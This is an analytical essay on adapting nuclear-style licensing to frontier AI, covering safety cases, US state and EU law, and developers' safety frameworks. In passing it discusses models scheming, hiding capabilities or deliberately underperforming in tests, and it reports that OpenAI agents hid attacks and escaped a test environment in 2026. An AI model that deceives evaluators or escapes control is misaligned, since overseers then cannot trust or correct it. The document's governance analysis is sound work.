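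A nuclear site also needs a competent licensee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He blamed recent mistakes on how fast and flexibly people there work. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that Robinson had been there for three and a half years and was among the longest-serving employees. A company that has grown so quickly has had little time to build the experience that ONR expects a new licensee to show.

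This is one former employee's view. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. An inspector could check the first two claims with existing methods, by reading procedures, interviewing staff and watching them work. ONR's period of shadow working would also transfer fairly easily. A regulator could probably start assessing organisational competence sooner than anything else missing from frontier AI.

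### What a frontier safety case can show

DeepMind's case is a good test because it sets out its reasoning more openly than most. In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

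The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To support the first, DeepMind compared models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. Barrett and colleagues found little evidence for this beyond a short paragraph, and offered two counterexamples. One was the CrowdStrike outage, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The other was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

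The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so they provide little evidence of how often a saboteur would succeed, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike case alone weakens the premise as DeepMind stated it, because one harmful change got through ordinary checks without exceptional stealth.

For the second premise, DeepMind tested the model on tasks that needed stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped. The model might also have deliberately underperformed in the tests, or might have tools in real use that it lacked in the tests.

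An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an inspector is 80% sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failed test makes the inspector almost 99% sure that the model lacks it. If a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, because the tests are narrow or the model might hide its ability, the inspector's confidence rises only to about 86%. Barrett and colleagues did not publish such figures because they considered the inputs too subjective. Testing for stealth has a further problem, because a model capable of stealth is better able to hide that ability.

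The review has its own limits. The six reviewers relied mainly on published material, so they may have missed evidence that DeepMind held. They judged the case by the standard for a decision, although it was unclear whether the company had used it in one or written it only as research. Their work took about four person-months, longer than many developers would want to wait for a release.

Feakins and colleagues make the more general criticism that most AI safety cases argue a finished model is safe to release because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it. In aviation, by contrast, testing an engine against bird strikes is one part of a much longer argument about how engineers designed and built it. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

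The paper's outline starts from the claim that a system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It then gives controls for two hazards (help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that conceal their real aims) during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, a developer might accept that it cannot remove all the relevant information from its training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add further safeguards for requests that still get through. It would then record the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. This is a better record of decisions than a set of test scores, but the outline does not estimate the size of the remaining risk.

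AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases harms a developer's reasoning and that companies should concentrate on gathering evidence about risks, according to Feakins and colleagues. They reply that preparing a proper safety case involves gathering that evidence throughout development. The disagreement is partly about what happens in practice, since a company that has to defend a conclusion may stop looking for evidence against it.

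### More capable models

DeepMind's argument depends on what Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do, so DeepMind did not have to show that the model's aims were safe, which is harder. Developers cannot keep making arguments of this kind as models improve. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their attacks, so it would be difficult to claim that they were incapable of stealth.

The developer of a much more capable model would have to show instead that its safeguards would hold even if the model worked against them, or that the model would not try to cause harm. The AI Security Institute and others have published outlines of both arguments, but these are far from finished cases. Hastings-Woodhouse calls alignment (making systems behave as intended) an open research problem for systems more intelligent than people, and one that may take more than the next few years to solve. Barrett and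 colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-risk release of a system whose workings nobody understands. These points support the view that full safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible.

The effect of a licence would then depend heavily on its wording. A duty like condition 14 concerns the process of producing safety cases, so a developer might comply by following a careful process and acknowledging the gaps in its argument. A duty like condition 23 would prohibit a very advanced model until somebody could write an adequate safety case for it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants something similar for a government project, with development stopping at fixed checkpoints unless the project has made a positive case that continuing is safe.

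### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern the early atomic age, military strategy or international agreements. A newer and smaller group, which Hatz describes as quite optimistic, deals with domestic safety regulation. These works generally propose adapting nuclear oversight instead of copying it, for instance by letting private auditors check a developer's governance while a public body evaluates the most dangerous capabilities.

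She also collects objections from critics who find the comparison misleading. They argue that nuclear weapons are one narrow military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is intangible and hard to detect, and that private companies lead AI development. They add that AI is developing quickly and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about its risks.

Several of these objections are stronger against an arms treaty than against a site licence. A licence regulates what an operator does at a plant, and electricity, like AI, is used throughout the economy. Private ownership is no obstacle, since companies can hold nuclear licences. But the objections about speed, intangible software and disputed risks apply directly to licensing, because an inspector has to decide what is adequate.

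Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes or make ambitious policies easier to discuss. She accepts that transferring a nuclear policy directly to AI would require the two fields to be much more alike. Her argument therefore supports studying the British licence more than copying its 36 conditions.

Public calls for nuclear-style safety mean different things. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) presents Robinson's essay as a call for regulation. Other reports of the essay emphasise how the companies should operate, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. Constantin quotes Robinson as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." Nuclear engineers know both how to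 build layers of protection and how those layers fail. The US congressman Ro Khanna went further in September, proposing a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, advance certification that developers can contain their models, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without that certification (Khanna, 2026).

The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj draws a different lesson from the nuclear industry in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He argues that a serious accident at one AI company could damage them all, and that a reckless company puts pressure on the others to follow. He considers government regulation essential but thinks the companies should act sooner by regulating themselves, as the nuclear industry did. American reactor operators, for example, set up a joint inspection body within a year of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

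Such a body could help create the good practice that frontier AI lacks. However, most American reactor operators in 1979 were local monopolies that lost little by sharing safety lessons. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a company trains its models.

### The reply from 1959

Supporters of licensing can answer that Britain began to license reactors in 1959, before any of this knowledge had matured. The designs were new and the inspectors had little settled practice to draw on. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal nuclear safety case to 1965, and the framework behind ONR's numerical benchmarks came in 1992.

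| What inspectors rely on | British reactors in 1959 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between exposure and harm | Rough estimates, but measurable doses | No unit of exposure |
| Numerical risk targets | No national framework | No agreed targets |
| Good practice | Little | Little for models, more for computer security |
| Slow, documented change | Years to build each reactor | New models within months |
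| Bounded site | Yes | For data centres, but not for weights or agents |
| Competent operator | Utilities new to reactors, with help from a state research body | Rich companies with little outside assurance |

British nuclear inspectors developed numerical targets and a large body of good practice while they were already regulating, which suggests that a regulator can issue licences before it has either. An AI regulator might do the same. The history does not show that learning in this way was safe, because there were few reactors and the lack of a second Windscale fire in the early years could have been luck.

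The early inspectors also had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. They could measure radiation with instruments, and a reactor could not copy itself or leave the site. Their most important advantage was time. The redesign at Hartlepool took nearly 18 months, and the utility still wanted the same two reactors afterwards. AI models went from solving almost none of the hardest FrontierMath problems to solving almost all of them in less time than that. If an AI regulator took as long to settle a dispute, the developer could already have replaced the model.

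## How far do existing AI laws already set goals and not rules?

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These laws leave most of the framework's content to the company, and they do not require any official to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing broad duties that require someone to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and a voluntary code explains in more detail how to meet those duties.

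### The framework duty in three American states

California acted first. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. The text of the new law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the framework duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the state's compute threshold. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten topics:

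1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the safeguards, when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
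6. updating the framework
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion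 or theft if a person did it.

California's definition specifies how bad an incident must be, but each developer decides what likelihood of an incident requires it to act. ONR's benchmarks for nuclear accidents specify both a number of deaths and a yearly frequency.

The tenth topic covers risks like the one that OpenAI's agents created when they escaped an internal evaluation in the summer of 2026.

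New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

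Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. It covers the same ten topics and adds an annual independent audit, but does not require developers to have a framework until January 2028. California's framework duty is therefore the only one of the three in force in December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless argues that the three laws together form a national standard in practice, because developers will operate the same models in these states and everywhere else.

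### The missing test of adequacy

The word "adequacy" appears only in the fourth topic on the list, which requires the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards. None of the three laws requires the safeguards to be adequate or gives an official the power to reject a framework because they are not.

In an invented example of model weight theft, a developer's framework lets any engineer copy unreleased weights with a manager's permission and promises a yearly security review. The managers approve every copy, and the security team holds its review on time. Two hundred engineers soon have copies, and one sells his to a foreign government. The developer has covered the seventh topic, published its approach and followed it. An inspector enforcing a duty such as "make and implement adequate arrangements" could have objected on first reading the framework. California's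 attorney general would have a case under the framework duty only if somebody had copied the weights without permission or the team had skipped its review.

A lawyer could argue that the statutes imply a minimum standard. All three define a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that could not mitigate anything might not count as a framework. A framework that leaves out one of the ten topics does not comply. New York's "in detail" requirement rules out a page of general statements. California's legislature also declared in the law's findings that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care, but that declaration imposes no duty. These arguments could probably defeat an empty or incomplete framework, but they would not help much against a weak one that is complete and detailed.

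The duties in all three statutes add to a company's existing obligations, so other law may still apply. For example, a person harmed by a careless developer might sue for negligence. But such a claim usually comes after the harm, whereas ONR can object to a licensee's arrangements before any harm occurs.

Few people have a formal right to object to a developer's framework. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of developers' own assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but it has no role in approving frameworks. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue a developer for not following its framework. Anyone can criticise the published version, but the developer is free to ignore the criticism.

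New York and Illinois have one provision that looks like licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must name the company, its addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither Act includes a power to refuse a statement because the company's safeguards are poor, so the process is closer to registering a business than to licensing a reactor. Developers must also share the cost of administering the law, which could help pay for expert staff.

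### What New York removed and might restore

New York came close to adopting an external standard. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibited them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. "Unreasonable" is as open-ended as "adequate", and a court would have had to decide what it meant. But under the draft, the state could have argued that a developer's safeguards were too weak even if the developer had followed its own document perfectly.

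Neither provision is in the amended Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law also omitted the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The draft defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended Act covers smaller disasters than the draft did but requires developers to do less to prevent them.

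In May 2026 a state senator proposed restoring a standard. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would review the standards every year and update them for new science, new models and any incidents. The bill was still in committee that June. A second bill from the same senator, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would have outside verifiers identify where a framework lacks the detail needed to judge whether the company has complied.

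The office already has power to make rules that implement the RAISE Act, and the Act specifically mentions extra reporting and publication requirements. Someone could argue that this power extends to minimum standards, but the separate bill on the subject suggests that its sponsor did not want to rely on that argument.

### How a developer can change its framework

All three states require a developer to review its framework at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's consent to the change.

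Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model if novices using it can complete more than 20% of the steps in a test related to biological weapons. Novices using its new model complete 30%. The company could raise its limit to 40%, release the model, and publish the new limit and its reasons. The three statutes prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but they do not clearly require the company to publish the new limit before relying on it, so the public might see the reasons only after the release.

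They would still have some information during that month. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments of the model and their results. An attentive reader could notice the 30% score, or at least a summary of it, and compare it with the 20% limit in the old framework.

Nuclear licensees can revise most of their arrangements without permission too, but ONR could use its approval power to stop a licensee from changing a limit like this one without its agreement. California has no equivalent power. In New York and Illinois, the closest equivalent is a minor power over timing. A developer there needs the state agency's agreement to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself.

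### The European Union's duties and its Code of Practice

European law works in layers. The top one is Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it is much broader than California's catastrophic risk. Providers have four duties:

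- to evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks
- to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The last of these duties closely resembles a nuclear licence condition. None of the four names a test, score or security product. A provider that fully followed its own security plan could still breach Article 55 if the plan was inadequate, but it would not breach the framework duty in the three states for that reason.

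The Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, sits below the Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the nine-month drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. In the chapter's first commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework to set out how they will keep the systemic risks from their models "acceptable".

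The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) gives some guidance on how good the measures have to be. Signatories recognise that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This standard rises as methods improve, without anyone amending the Code, and sounds more demanding than the relevant good practice that ONR expects.

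A standard based on the state of the art can also be too weak, because the best available method may still be poor if no developer knows how to contain a dangerous model. The requirement for "acceptable" risk could address this, since a developer would have to hold back a model whose risks it could not make acceptable. But someone has to define "acceptable", and the company that writes the framework makes the first attempt.

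Signing the Code is voluntary, and its legal effect is limited. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it complies until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The article attaches no such presumption to a code, so a signatory must still demonstrate that it complies.

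A company that does not sign the Code has the same four duties, but it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It therefore faces a more open-ended judgement of whether its methods are adequate. A large company might accept that if it thinks the Code's methods are unsuitable or too costly and is confident it can defend its own. British approved codes of practice treat alternative methods in much the same way.

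The Commission makes these judgements without a licensing stage, since Article 55 does not require its approval before a release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled, and that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's July 2026 amendments delayed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months but rolled back nothing already in force. That includes Article 55, which had been in force for nearly a year by then.

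### Following a plan and having a good one

A British nuclear licensee has to satisfy ONR that its safety arrangements are good enough and that it follows them. Under the framework duty in the American states, a developer has to show only that it follows its own arrangements.

| Law | Who writes the arrangements | Must they be adequate, or only followed? | Can the regulator require approval? | Do changes need consent? | What must the company publish? |
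|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear site licence | Licensee | Adequate and followed | Yes, for parts that ONR specifies | Only for approved parts | No general duty to publish arrangements |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Only followed | No | No, but the developer must publish its reasons within 30 days | Framework, and a report on each new model |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer, "in detail" | Only followed | No | As in California | As in California |
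| Illinois SB 315, framework duty from 2028 | Developer | Only followed | No | As in California | As in California, plus the audit report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Developer, using the Code or its own method | Adequate cybersecurity under the Act; "acceptable" risk under the Code | No approval before release under Article 55 | Not under Article 55 | Nothing under Article 55 itself |

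The American laws are stricter than the nuclear licence about publication. They require frontier developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the public cannot expect to read all of Sellafield's licence arrangements. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

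These laws also contain many fixed rules, such as the annual review, the 30-day period and the revenue limit, and in that respect they resemble the nuclear licence. Unlike the licence, they don't set a goal, which makes them management-based regulation in its simplest form.

This form can treat a careful company worse than a careless one. Suppose one developer promises to run 12 safety tests before each release and runs 11, while another promises three and runs all three. Only the second has complied, even though the first is safer if the tests are equally useful. An adequacy requirement would let a regulator object to the second developer's plan as well.

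### The case for starting with published promises

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters see the law as a critical first step towards transparency, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. A company can also abandon a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires the company to have a framework and explain any material change to it, and the company faces a civil penalty if it doesn't follow the framework.

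The framework duty also helps employees report safety failures. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the attorney general. Because of the duty, a tester can report that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework. Otherwise, she would usually need reasonable cause to believe that the company posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, which is hard to show about an unreleased model.

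Published frameworks could also help build the established good practice that frontier AI lacks. If every large developer has to describe its methods under the same ten headings, officials can compare the methods and see which ones last. A state office that tried to judge their adequacy today might get it wrong. Toner and Fist recommended a similar order in 2023, with reporting first and required tests later.

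Bennear found that factories under planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than other factories did, which gives this argument some support. Writing a plan can lead managers to notice cheap improvements. But a factory can measure its releases every year, and its managers save money when they waste fewer chemicals. A developer that tolerates a small chance of catastrophe may notice no loss until the catastrophe happens.

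### The level of safety remains the company's choice

Under the state framework duty, a developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous, how strong its safeguards should be and how much risk may remain. The company willing to take the largest risk can write the most permissive framework. If a competitor then relaxes its own limits to keep up, the law only requires it to explain the change.

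Publication restrains companies only if somebody reacts. Customers might, but a customer who wants the most capable model bears little of the risk it poses to strangers. Journalists and investors can embarrass a company, and legislators can pass a stricter law. The legislators' response matters most, because the argument for a first step assumes that another will follow. New York's minimum-standards bill would be such a step. So far, however, both California and New York have enacted weaker laws than their legislatures first considered.

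The EU's approach is less open to this criticism, since a developer cannot satisfy Article 55 merely by keeping its promises. But the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will interpret "adequate" and "acceptable". If it accepts whatever signatories write, EU law will work much like California's.

### Federal pre-emption

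Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Two federal drafts in 2026 would displace the state laws, but neither had become law by early December.

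The first draft came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would have to take steps to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

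Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a standard independent of anything the company has written. Depending on its final wording, it could allow an official to object to a weak framework even if the developer had followed it exactly. The blocking power would resemble ONR's power to order a shutdown. Replacing the state laws with this draft would bring American law closer to the nuclear model, whereas the House draft appears to keep more of the states' emphasis on disclosure.

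## How vague are the safety arrangements that AI developers write for themselves?

A nuclear licensee's own documents turn the vague conditions of its licence into specific limits, such as the 40°C operating rule for the storage pond. A frontier safety framework should likewise turn a broad duty into checkable limits. The leading developers' frameworks are specific about deadlines and reports, but rarely about how dangerous a model may become or how well its safeguards must work.

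Two of the leading developers keep one document for the law and another for their wider policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets California's law and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the foundation of its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, alongside its better-known voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Google's equivalent is the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

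### The wording on biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. For known weapons, their commitments look like this:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
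| Test | None named in advance; the company argues from all its evidence | Tests with preset scores that the framework does not state, then a "holistic judgment" |
| Safeguard | Protections at least as strong as the present ones | "Appropriate" measures that bring risk down to "acceptable levels" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
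| Exceptions | No guarantee against attackers who keep adapting | Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections |

Neither company defines "significantly" or "meaningful". Suppose a developer asks 40 science graduates to complete a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a weapon. Twelve of the 20 who can use the model succeed, compared with eight of the 20 who cannot. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Even if a larger trial confirmed the gap, developers could honestly disagree about whether raising the success rate from 40% to 60% was significant help.

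OpenAI does define the baseline for comparison as the set of tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model only with the previous one and find a small improvement every time, even as the total improvement grew large. OpenAI's examples are less useful, because many models would fit the descriptions of both the lowest tier and the next. A model in the lowest tier can troubleshoot common failures and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, while a model in the next tier gives detailed information that allows "accurate and successful troubleshooting".

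Anthropic's safeguard is the most concrete entry in the table. The company promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. An evaluator with access to both versions could attack them in the same way and compare the results. OpenAI's legal framework has no such benchmark and does not link specific safeguards to each tier. A reviewer at ailabwatch made a similar complaint about the 2025 document in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found it clearly better than its predecessor, but thought it "isn't much of a commitment", since the parts on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance.

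For the new weapons threshold, Anthropic openly promises less than it thinks the industry needs. It recommends that developers whose models reach the threshold have security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats.

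ONR judges whether a nuclear site's safety arrangements are adequate. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It suggests the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

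Google's framework defines capability levels at which a model could become severely dangerous without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said in February 2025 that if a model reached such a level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help the development of safe AI. Google therefore decides whether the risk is material, which authorities are appropriate and whether telling them would help, and it commits only to aim to tell them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk's review of the April 2026 version, found improvements, including a higher security standard, but called the new governance section thin and said that Google still relied on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

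### Promises that an outsider can check

Some commitments need no interpretation, and anyone can check whether their deadlines are met. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months and to disclose each redaction. It also promises to publish any new version of its policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. OpenAI has 30 days to publish material changes to its legal framework, with its reasons.

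Other commitments are precise, but outsiders cannot check whether they are kept. Anthropic undertakes to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and to update its board every quarter on reported breaches of the policy. OpenAI states that it encrypts the weights of unreleased models, and that it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outward connections "by default". An inspector with access could verify all of this. The statement about isolation became important that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. But OpenAI describes a precaution without promising that it will work, and the words "by default" allow exceptions.

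OpenAI's most important promise is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. Even an inspector with full access would have to decide what level was acceptable before judging whether OpenAI had kept that promise. Some passages in the company's safety arrangements require so little that OpenAI could hardly breach them. The section on outside experts consists of three sentences about what the company "may" do, so OpenAI could consult nobody and still comply with it.

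### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more exact. A company can cross it in two ways, one of which is a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. The policy gives an example. If computation and algorithms would each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the improvement would have to be:

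9 × 9 = 81

The threshold is hard to apply because it depends on a baseline, the rate of progress without significant help from AI. Developers now use AI throughout their research, so they have to estimate that rate. In an invented example, a company's combined improvement in one year is 40-fold. It has crossed the threshold if the baseline is 6, which requires a 36-fold improvement, but not if the baseline is 9, which requires 81-fold.

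Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February 2026. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic admits in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

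The definition was tested in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had read an unpublished version of the August report and seen other private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold in its policy, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the day before the prospectus, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the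 assessment concerned a single model and the prospectus a trend.

A member of the public could not have worked out from the policy which answer was right. The published threshold was still useful, because METR could disagree with the company about something definite.

### What happened to the specific promises

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained more fixed commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It also promised to test models every three months and to maintain a sixfold "buffer" so that the tests would give early warning.

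A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left basic techniques out of some tests, and failed to allow for the sixfold buffer when designing the tests in one area. It judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the buffer. It also replaced tests named in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from danger.

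These changes had good technical reasons. Staff had rushed tests to meet the three-month deadline, and researchers could not predict capabilities well enough to justify an exact buffer. But when a company relaxes a rule after failing to meet it, whatever the reason, outsiders learn not to rely on the next rule. Anthropic concluded instead that its policies needed more flexibility.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its main security standard. The standard's scope already left out the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version left out all sophisticated insiders. A skilled engineer who stole a model's weights could therefore fall outside it. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could manage such a theft, and that criminals seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a released model than to steal its weights.

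Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summed up the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. The biggest change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. It described a collective action problem: if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

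An appendix now makes some of Anthropic's promises conditional on its rivals' capabilities and safeguards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its most capable models, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals can make such arguments, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which rivals are close behind and their safeguards are mixed or unknown. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in such cases.

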